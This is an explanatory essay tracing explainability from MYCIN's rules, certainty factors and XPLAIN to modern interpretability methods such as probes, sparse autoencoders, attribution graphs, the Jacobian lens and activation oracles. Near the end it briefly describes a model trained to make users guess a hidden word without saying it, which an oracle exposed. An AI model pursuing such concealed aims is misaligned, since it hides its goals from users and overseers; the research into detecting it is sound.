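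The HOW command works in the opposite direction, tracing a finding back to its source. If the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites rule 27 and gives the strength of the evidence. If the physician asks how it established the staining result, the program responds with "You said so" and the number of the question the physician answered.

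Both commands read from a record that MYCIN built during the consultation. The record listed every goal, the questions and rules the program had used to pursue that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded. The answers therefore described rules that had actually run. If a programmer had instead written the explanations in advance, they could have become wrong when someone changed the code and forgot to update the text.

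The explanation facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, and the team realised at its weekly meetings that an English version would help physicians. Randall Davis then developed it into the WHY and HOW commands. The team later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program.

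Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, notes that MYCIN's HOW explanations helped programmers less than one might expect. The programmers' hardest bugs came from unexpected interactions among rules, and a list of the rules that fired does not show why they interacted badly. The explanations also left out parts of MYCIN that were ordinary LISP code, such as the code that generated lists of recommended drugs.

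### What the certainty factors measured

The 0.8 in the *Neisseria* rule is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). If two rules support the same conclusion with factors X and Y, MYCIN combines them as X + Y(1 − X). For example, rules at 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 to certainty, and the second closes half of it. The order doesn't matter, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8. A third rule at 0.4 would raise the total to 0.88.

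Anyone can check this arithmetic, but its effects are not obvious from reading the rules. MYCIN treated a conclusion as unknown unless its certainty exceeded 0.2. Two rules at 0.1 give 0.19, which is still unknown, but a third raises the certainty to 0.27, which may allow further rules to fire. The certainty also depends on how the rule writer divides the evidence among rules. Suppose that any of three findings supports a diagnosis at 0.5. In ordinary logic, a single rule with "or" between the findings is equivalent to three separate rules. In MYCIN, if all three findings are definitely present, the single rule gives 0.5 and the separate rules give 0.875.

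A worse surprise was that one contrary rule could cancel most of the support from many others. MYCIN originally added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how eight or nine supporting rules could bring the evidence in favour to 0.999, and one contrary rule at 0.8 would then reduce the result to 0.199, just below the threshold. The team changed the formula in about 1977, and the same evidence then gave a result above 0.99.

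The people who wrote the factors did not agree on what the numbers meant. Some factors came from published statistics on disease, but most mixed probability with how serious it would be to miss a diagnosis. For burned patients, the rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, an aggressive organism that resists many antibiotics, so that the program would be sure to consider treating it. A factor of 0.2 could mean that the evidence was weak or that the rule's author was unsure how strong it was. Experts also chose 0.2 and 0.8 more often than other values, and the team suspected that 0.2 was popular because it was the smallest value that passed the threshold.

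In February 1976, members of the MYCIN project argued by email about the certainty factors attached to its rules. Victor Yu, who was writing the rules for meningitis, used many factors below 0.2 and relied on them to add up. William Clancey, then a doctoral student, objected that several such rules, each of which looked reasonable alone, might fire together in a combination that made no medical sense. Jan Aikins wondered whether it was wise to define the numbers precisely, because physicians elsewhere might then reject MYCIN for using the wrong ones.

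An experiment by Clancey and Greg Cooper in 1979 showed that the exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors mattered little. They reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to a coarser scale. When the only positive values were a third, two thirds and 1, MYCIN listed different organisms in five cases but changed its treatment in only one. Even when the only positive values were 0.5 and 1, the treatment stayed the same in seven cases, probably because one drug often works against many organisms.

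This is reassuring about MYCIN's advice, but it does not settle what its certainty factors measure. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that their original definition was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. It also found that a consistent interpretation requires, among other things, that pieces of evidence be independent given whether the hypothesis is true. Two rules that respond to the same symptom would violate this condition, and MYCIN would count the symptom twice.

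### Reasons and strategies missing from the rules

Another of MYCIN's rules had puzzled Clancey since his early days on the project: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." He recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he understood all the words but not why the rule was correct.

Tetracycline, an antibiotic, settles in growing bones and can permanently discolour a child's teeth. Clancey (1983) points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that neither fact appears in MYCIN's rule against giving the drug to children, or anywhere else in the rule base. MYCIN's WHY command could therefore print the rule but could not justify it. This matters most when someone ought to break the rule. A physician who knows about the discolouration may still give tetracycline to a child whose infection could be fatal, because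 saving the child's life matters more than preventing stained teeth. MYCIN had no way of making that comparison.

Clancey discovered how much MYCIN's rules left unexplained when he built GUIDON, a program that used them to teach medical students. He found that some rules, such as the one that male patients are not pregnant, need almost no justification. Rules about causes need much more, and it is hard to know where to stop. A full account of the tetracycline rule would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey concluded that an explanation can stop when it reaches something the listener already accepts, such as that black teeth are undesirable.

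When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively, so the engineers had not simply neglected to write the reasons down. The physicians no longer went through the intermediate steps, which are the same for every patient. Clancey thought skipping these steps was efficient for ordinary cases, and that a program that reasoned through every cause would often get stuck because nobody can directly observe most stages of an infection. But a student trying to remember the rules or a physician with an unusual case needs the reasons.

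MYCIN's rules also left its strategy implicit. One rule, about alcoholism as a risk factor for certain kinds of meningitis, checks that the patient is over 17 before checking whether the patient is an alcoholic. Swapping the two conditions would leave the rule logically the same, but physicians would then have to answer needless questions about whether young children are alcoholics. The order reflects a belief that children are rarely alcoholics, which the rule does not state.

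Other orderings in MYCIN were accidental. When several rules bore on the same goal, the program tried them in numerical order, the order in which people had typed them in. If it asked about alcohol before steroids, the only reason might be that rule 535 comes before rule 543. Someone reading the rule base would have trouble telling this accidental order from the deliberate order inside the alcoholism rule.

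Clancey called MYCIN's rules "links without labels" because they connected facts without recording the kind of connection. The rule base did not state that *E. coli* is a bacterium, for example. It also did not record why rules were revised. Rule 37 had no condition about hospitals in Shortliffe's account but had one in the version that Scott and colleagues printed a year later, and a reader who compares the two has to guess the reason for the change.

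Clancey and colleagues reorganised MYCIN's knowledge in a new program, NEOMYCIN, and put its strategy in separate, general rules, such as pursuing the common causes of a disease before the unusual ones. To untangle the old rules, they spent many hours consulting the people who had written them. Clancey had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he thought it would have been more accurate to label it as the team's representations of what three named physicians knew.

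### Keeping the reasons

William Swartout, a computer scientist at MIT, tried to prevent reasons from getting lost. He worked with a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. As Swartout (1981) describes in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, he had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

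The program could already translate its own code into English. If a user typed "why" when it requested the patient's calcium level, it displayed a message saying that it was beginning therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. The message did not explain what calcium had to do with digitalis. Some of the program's longer explanations were full of bookkeeping steps, such as adding a condition to a list, that the computer needed but that would only confuse a physician.

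Swartout compared such a program to a recipe. A cook can bake a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. Similarly, a programmer needs medical reasons to write the code, but the computer can run it without them, so they tend to be left out of the program.

His solution, XPLAIN, was an automatic programmer that wrote the advice program and recorded how it did so. People gave it two kinds of knowledge. The first was a model of causes. For example, low potassium, high calcium and too much digitalis can each make other parts of the heart take over from its natural pacemaker, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance. The second was a set of general principles for treatment. One was that if a finding in the patient can cause the same dangerous change as the drug, the program should check for it and reduce the dose if it is present.

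XPLAIN started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into smaller goals. When it reached the goal of anticipating toxicity, it looked for findings in the causal model that fitted the principle. Low potassium and high calcium both did, so it wrote a check for each. It kept breaking goals down until every step was a basic operation, and stored the whole tree of decisions.

XPLAIN gave a more useful answer when a physician typed "why" in response to the question about potassium. It explained that low potassium and digitalis can disturb the heart in the same way, so the program reduces the dose when potassium is low. XPLAIN took the goal in this explanation from the stored tree, the causes from the model and the action from the principle. It could also explain the arithmetic for a particular patient. In an example in Swartout (1983), *XPLAIN*, the program multiplies the dose of 0.25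 by 0.8 to get 0.20 because the patient's calcium is 13, which is above the threshold of 11.

When Swartout had to state the reasons, he found a mistake in the old program that reading its code had not revealed, even though the code was readable. The program had treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as making patients more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema did not fit the principle, so Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis by the kidneys, which lets the drug build up. The adjustment for myxedema therefore belonged in the part of the program that dealt with excretion.

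XPLAIN reproduced major portions of the digitalis program but not all of it, and it could not explain some of the medical conditions that its automatic programmer had checked. Its justifications were also limited to what people had put into the causal model. For example, it could cite that low potassium disturbs the heart but could not explain why.

Swartout also considered working backward from a finished program to the reasons behind it. This approach appealed because it might have worked for programs that weren't designed to be explained. He concluded that it would need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN already had, and that several different reasons might fit the same code.

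Clancey came to doubt that a justification could be an objective record of why a rule is true. In 1993 he argued that people can rationalise the same rule in many ways, and that recording what was wrong with the rule's previous version is more useful. Such a note beside rule 37 would have explained the new condition about hospitals. But it would record the designers' thinking, and Preece observes that such records are more relevant to a program's maintainers than to its users.

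### What happens when programs grow

MYCIN was fairly easy to follow, partly because its chains of rules were short. Preece notes that traces become harder to understand as the chains get longer. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of rules, from 19,900 pairs among 200 rules to 124,750 among 500. Most pairs are unrelated, but nobody can establish that by reading the rules one at a time. XCON, a commercial expert system that grew to thousands of rules, became a heavy burden to maintain.

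Clancey regarded a rule base as a program like any other, with the same need for documentation and good structure. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that many large conventional programs had already become incomprehensible. Teams had patched them for years, some of the original programmers had left, and no individual understood the result. People kept relying on these programs because they seemed to work.

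Climate models, a more recent example, contain much well-understood physics in code that scientists wrote and can read. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that tracing a model's successes and failures to particular parts of it is still very hard. The modules for the atmosphere, oceans and ice constantly exchange results, and modellers adjust them to work well together. An error in one may compensate for an error in another, so improving one module can make the whole model worse. In Creel's terms, scientists may have structural transparency for each line of code and still lack functional transparency for the model.

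Even in routine work, programmers spend much of their time understanding code. In a field study that Xin Xia and colleagues published in 2018, professional developers spent more than half of their time on it, including time reading documents and web pages. So calling code readable means that a trained person can understand it with enough effort, and a large system may take more effort than anyone can give.

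Language models now write a lot of code. It has the same form as human-written code and anyone with the training can read it, but there may be no author who remembers what it was for. In a 2026 experiment, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, and let a randomly chosen group use an AI assistant. The assisted group did worse on a later test of concepts, code reading and debugging, and was not significantly faster on average. Some participants learned more by using the assistant in ways that kept them thinking about the problem.

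This experiment suggests that people can produce working code without gaining the understanding they would have needed to write it themselves. It tested people learning a new library, so it does not show how well an experienced reviewer can understand AI-written code. Clancey had to recover the reasons behind MYCIN's rules by questioning the people who wrote them, but if a model wrote the code and the programmer did not follow it closely, there may be nobody to question.

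### Does readability come from the labels?

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI researchers for giving parts of their programs impressive names such as UNDERSTAND and then taking the names as evidence of what the programs did. He suggested that they call the procedure G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth extended this criticism to interpretability in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He used a well-known causal model with five variables. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The variable names make the model look easy to understand, but its mathematics does not use them. The same structure could describe how the season affects room temperature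 and exercise, which affect sleep and then the next day's productivity. Replacing the five names with random strings makes the model look obscure without changing its calculations.

According to Wentworth, interpreting a system means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. On this view, finding out what an unlabelled variable stands for is the same problem as doing so for a neuron, and people are no better at it. He even thought neural networks had an advantage, because their lack of labels makes it obvious that people don't know what the parts stand for.

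Each medical property in MYCIN had a phrase for use in explanations, such as "is febrile". If a programmer had replaced this phrase with "is allergic to penicillin", MYCIN would have made the same diagnoses but given false explanations of them. Clancey had a similar worry about alcoholism. MYCIN did not represent what alcoholism is, so he wondered in what sense its rules made anything explicit.

But MYCIN also stored the wording of the questions it asked physicians. If the programmer had changed "Is the patient febrile?" to a question about penicillin, physicians would have typed in different answers and the diagnoses would have gone wrong. In a system like this, some labels help connect the symbols to the patient, even though the calculations don't use them.

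Labels in hand-written programs can be ambiguous or wrong about what the symbols stand for. One person who tried the digitalis program did not know how to answer a question about whether the patient's renal function was stable, because the patient's kidneys were working abnormally but steadily. MYCIN's users had to say whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and its builders could only hope that physicians and rule writers meant the same thing by the word. Meanings also changed as the rule base grew. Clancey found that "significance" originally concerned one question but came to cover both evidence of infection and freedom from contamination.

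Still, it helps to have a claim to check. The designers of the digitalis program could state that a certain number stood for the blood calcium level, and anyone could check whether it came from the right laboratory test. With an unlabelled neuron, researchers first have to form a hypothesis about what it represents. Wentworth's comparison is fairer when applied to causal models whose variables a machine has inferred from data. Nobody intended those variables to mean anything in particular, so any name added later is only a guess.

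Two replies to Wentworth's post discussed model size. One commenter agreed with the main point but thought the title too strong. The commenter thought it reasonable to call a probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled parameters more interpretable than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same task, but considered neither interpretable in practice if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. The commenter suspected that probabilistic models would need billions of unlabelled parts to match human-level AI. According to the other reply, flexible probabilistic models generally need about as many parameters as neural networks. They can be much smaller only when people already understand the process well enough to simplify it, or when the data are too noisy to support a more complicated model.

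Some structure also remains after the names are removed. Someone looking at the scrambled pavement model can still see that the last variable depends on the others only through the one before it. This can be tested, because once the pavement's wetness is known, the season should provide no further information about whether it is slippery. But the structure is not enough to recover all the names. Rain and the sprinkler occupy matching positions in the diagram, so telling them apart would require the model's probabilities or some data.

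Explicit structure also makes knowledge easier to reuse. Swartout expected most of his principles for anticipating digitalis toxicity to work for other drugs if someone supplied a new causal model. XPLAIN could combine the principles with a causal model because it stored them separately, in a form its automatic programmer could match. Consistent random strings would have worked just as well as English words for this matching, but a physician would have needed the English words to check that the principles were good medicine.

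McDermott and Wentworth are right that familiar names can make people think they understand a system when they do not, but this does not show that hand-written systems are as hard to interpret as neural networks. In a small rule base, people can follow the calculations, and they can ask the designers what each symbol is supposed to mean and test the answer. Both advantages shrink as the system grows, and the second also requires that someone kept a record or is still available to ask.

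## How do researchers read what a trained network has learned?

No designer can explain what the internal parts of a trained network represent, but anyone with access to the network can record everything it computes. For example, they can log every activation GPT-J computes when it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", which is more detail than MYCIN kept about a consultation. The activations are only numbers, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what they mean.

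Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind GPT-J, Claude and nearly all other language models. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately. Both blocks add their results to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is its top prediction for the next token.

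### Which part of the input mattered?

Input attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. For an image classifier, the scores form a heat map over the picture. The simplest score is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when a given part of the input changes slightly.

Gradients can be misleading measures of importance. In the one-neuron fever classifier, the probability of fever at 41 °C is almost exactly 1, and one more degree could hardly raise it, so the gradient is only about 0.00002. Someone who took this as a measure of importance would conclude that temperature barely matters, even though it is the classifier's only input. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient over all temperatures between a baseline and the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. With a baseline of 37 °C, temperature gets a score of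 0.98, which is the whole rise in probability from 0.02 to 1. But a person has to choose the baseline, and a baseline of 40 °C would again give a score close to zero.

Heat maps are persuasive because the highlighted pixels usually lie on the object in the picture. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several mapping methods by replacing a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, which should greatly change any map that shows what the network had learned. Some maps did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed nearly the same because they mostly showed the edges in the picture.

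### Is the information there, and does the network use it?

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents which state a city is in. They run the model on many sentences about cities, save the activations at one layer, label each set with the correct state, and train the probe to predict the label. The probe is often a logistic regression, like the fever classifier, but with thousands of inputs instead of one. If it predicts the correct state for cities that were not in its training data, the activations contain that information.

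A probe may find information that the model doesn't use, because a model's activations at one layer are several thousand numbers that encode many facts about the text, and some of those facts may be by-products that play no part in later layers. A powerful probe could also compute the answer itself from simpler information, so researchers keep probes small. Probes are also limited to finding what researchers thought to look for.

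Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas and the same question about Oakland. The researcher runs the model on the Oakland prompt, saves one activation, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the Dallas prompt. If the answer moves from Austin towards Sacramento, later layers are using information about the city or its state from this activation. Meng and colleagues used this kind of test when they corrupted and restored GPT-J's activations. A related test, ablation, overwrites an activation with a neutral value to see whether the answer gets worse.

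The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. Both of these prompts ask for a capital, so exchanging activations between them will not reveal which parts of the network handle the word "capital". In ablation, setting an activation to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that unusual state may itself cause the damage. Many researchers therefore substitute the activation's average value. Both tests identify activations that matter, but a person still has to work out what those activations represent.

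### More features than neurons

Neurons are the obvious things to label, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in their own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text.

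The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction, which is a combination of neurons, and the directions overlap.

Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Suppose that their activations can be negative, and that they have to represent three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
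|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 0 |
| HTTP request | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Academic citation | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so no single label fits it, but anyone who knows the directions can recognise Korean text from the pair (1, 0). If Korean text and an HTTP request occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). If all three features occur together, the activations cancel to (0, 0), as if none were present. The scheme therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Many properties of text are sparse, since most passages contain no Korean and no HTTP requests.

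Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by training networks in which very few neurons could be active at once. The neurons were still polysemantic. An example with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, shows why. Only one feature occurs at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty when A occurs, but otherwise it can only give three tokens equal probability. Its average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, which is lower, so training pushes the neuron toward firing for two features.

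### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions after training. It is a second network that learns from the first one's activations and leaves the first one unchanged. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature strengths f:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

W_e is a table of weights, b_d and b_e are biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the strengths:

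x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the strengths multiplied by the weighting factor λ.

The two-neuron example shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the biases are zero and the decoder's columns are the three directions in the table. For Korean text, x is (1, 0), and the strengths (1, 0, 0) reconstruct it perfectly. The strengths (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) do too, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. Both have zero reconstruction error, but if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first set of strengths and 0.25 for the second. Training therefore favours the first set, which has only one active feature.

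An encoder for this example can take the dot product of x with each direction and apply ReLU. Korean text gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0). If Korean text and an HTTP request occur together, the encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which identifies the right features but at half their true strength. The penalty also distorts the strengths. For Korean text alone, lowering the strength from 1 to 0.95 adds a small reconstruction error but reduces the total loss from 0.1 to 0.0975.

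In a real network nobody knows the directions or how many there are, so researchers have to find them with gradient descent. Bricken and colleagues used a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and examined one with 4,096 features in detail. They chose a simple encoder because a more powerful one might recover features in the activations that the network itself cannot access.

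The extracted features have no labels at first. A person can look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common, but for tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model write the labels. One way to score a label is to mark words in sample texts, some where the feature was active and some where it was not. A language model then tries to pick out the correct markings using only the label. A high score means that the label predicts when the feature is active. Researchers can separately test whether the network uses the feature by changing its strength and observing the output.

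### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied Adebayo's check to sparse autoencoders. They compared each trained model in Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with versions whose weights were random. The random versions have learned nothing, so they predict text very badly. As a control, the team also fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of every token, so that the same word gave a different input each time it appeared.

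In the larger models, the labels for the random networks' features scored about as well as those for the trained networks' features. Only the control scored close to chance. An autoencoder can therefore produce thousands of accurately labeled features from an untrained network.

These features most likely come from the text itself. Particular words are rare, and a random network gives each one a consistent pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "serendipitous" and a language model can label it correctly. Heap and colleagues used toy networks to show that random weights might preserve sparse structure in the input, or even add to it, but they did not determine which happens in transformers.

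In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas most features in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The label scores did not reflect this difference. Among small models, however, label scores were lower for random networks than for trained ones, in line with an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues using one-layer models.

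Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language models intact and randomised parts of the autoencoders. In some versions they froze the decoder's directions at random values or let them move only slightly, and in another they froze the encoder. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for labels, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing one property of a subject without changing others, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. When some features occurred more often than others, by realistic amounts, three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for 71% of the variation but found only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones.

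Given these results, a readable label is weak evidence of learned knowledge. The label may describe the text correctly without reflecting anything the network gained from training. Some features may still reflect learning, but showing that a particular feature does requires a comparison with a random network and an experiment on that feature. The editing scores suggest that even a causal benchmark can be too easy.

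A better candidate is a measure of how features depend on each other. Farnik and colleagues, in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders so that each feature entering a block of the network would affect few of the features leaving it. The resulting connections were sparser in trained models than in randomised ones, which suggests that models learn sparse connections.

### Following a computation from start to finish

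A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one point, like a list of MYCIN's findings without the rules that produced them. To recover the steps, researchers use transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input using sparse features that can stand in for the neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a version whose features take input from one layer and contribute to the output of every later MLP. When they replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with it, this "replacement model" predicted the same next token as the original for half of a set of fairly difficult prompts.

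For any one prompt, they closed the remaining gap by adding error nodes, which hold whatever the features did not reproduce, and by fixing the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and each feature's direct effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. A feature's input is the sum of the effects that arrive at it. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows leading from the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes the weak ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. People then group the remaining features by hand.

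Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas or memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. Both paths lead to features that make it more likely to say "Austin". A direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributes.

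The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it against the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that were not capitals. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to what Evans required of tacit knowledge, because one internal state identifies Texas or California and another process uses it to find the capital.

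There are several ways for such a graph to mislead:

- Error nodes have no interpretation, and an important step may be hidden in one.
- The graph leaves out why attention moved information from one token to another. When a model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence, probably because it acted through attention.
- The replacement model can give the right output by a different mechanism from the original's.
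- Some confirmations are automatic. The team's method holds activations at imposed values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer agree with the graph by construction. For this reason they give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

The published examples are also successes. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

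Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits without training a second model. Their work is part of a dispute over whether neurons are already readable. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in activation between the two prompts by the effect of a small change in that activation on this measure. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "parents" and 1 for "parent", and each unit of activation raises the measure by 0.2, the neuron's score is 0.4.

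The researchers kept the neurons with the highest scores and set all the others to their average activations. Suppose the measure is 5 in the whole model, 1 with every neuron averaged, and 4.6 with only the chosen neurons working normally. The chosen circuit has a faithfulness of (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. The reverse test averages the chosen neurons and leaves the rest alone. If the circuit is complete, the faithfulness of the remaining neurons should be close to 0. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both tests, making it as compact as circuits built from autoencoder features.

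Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the MLP's output, after the network had mixed its neurons together. Measuring before the mixing gave circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better estimate of each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap. On the task about cities and capitals, the team found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them. This approach needs no error nodes. But a small circuit can still be hard to interpret, because researchers have to find out what each of the 200 neurons contributes, and that circuit covers only subject-verb agreement in simple sentences.

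All these methods describe activations, which exist only while the network is processing an input. The learned knowledge is in the weights. Parameter decomposition, which Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025 and tested on toy networks, splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights. A weight of 5, for instance, might consist of 3 from a component that handles plurals and 2 from one that handles capitals. Researchers train the components to be simple, and so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. They can check whether an input needs a component by removing the component and seeing whether the output changes. A person still has to work out what each component does, and another set of components might add up to the same weights.

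### Reading words in the middle layers

The last layer of a language model is easy to read because the model converts the list of numbers there into scores for words. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same conversion to earlier layers, skipping the layers in between. It works fairly well near the end of the network but badly near the beginning, where the model represents words by different directions from those in the last layer.

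In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Each entry in this one gives the effect of a small change in one number at a middle layer on one number in the final list, for the same token or a later one. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand texts to get one table J for each layer. To read an activation h, they compute

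lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the list, W_U is the model's table for converting the list into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result ranks the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging across texts is essential because a Jacobian from one text would also reflect how the model used the concept in that text.

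With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens also assigns each word a direction, so researchers can swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations without changing anything else. This changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, these swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

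The model seems to represent the animal before it has the number of legs. When the team exchanged the intermediate concepts, the change took effect earlier in the network than when they exchanged the answers directly. This suggests that the exchange does not work simply because the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8".

The lens also provides an example of information that is present but unused. When Claude reads a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appears in the readout whatever the task. If researchers replace it with "French", the model identifies the passage as French and names Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still writes fluent Spanish. A probe that detected the language would not reveal this difference.

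These experiments suggest that the lens misses a great deal. It can only name concepts that have a one-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and in about the first third of the network its output is mostly noise. The researchers also acknowledge that the lens does not explain how the concepts it shows got there. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the older logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version of GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. The Jacobian lens still did worse with more data. GPT-2 is much smaller than the models Anthropic studied, so the test provides little evidence about Claude, but it does suggest that the method may not transfer easily to other models.

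Later versions reduce the noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the derivatives pass back through the network so that errors build up less. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, included this change in a further refinement, the J++ lens. The original lens gives every position in the sample texts equal weight, even those with very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly discard the bad clusters. The result is still a single table for each layer. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, though they presented the work as preliminary.

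### Training a model to describe activations

A list of words falls short of an explanation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. In one demonstration, the other model had learned to make users guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle's answers revealed both the game and the word.

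According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text. A correct answer may therefore contain nothing that researchers couldn't learn by reading the text themselves. Oracles also need training questions with known answers, and nobody knows the answers for most of what happens inside a network.

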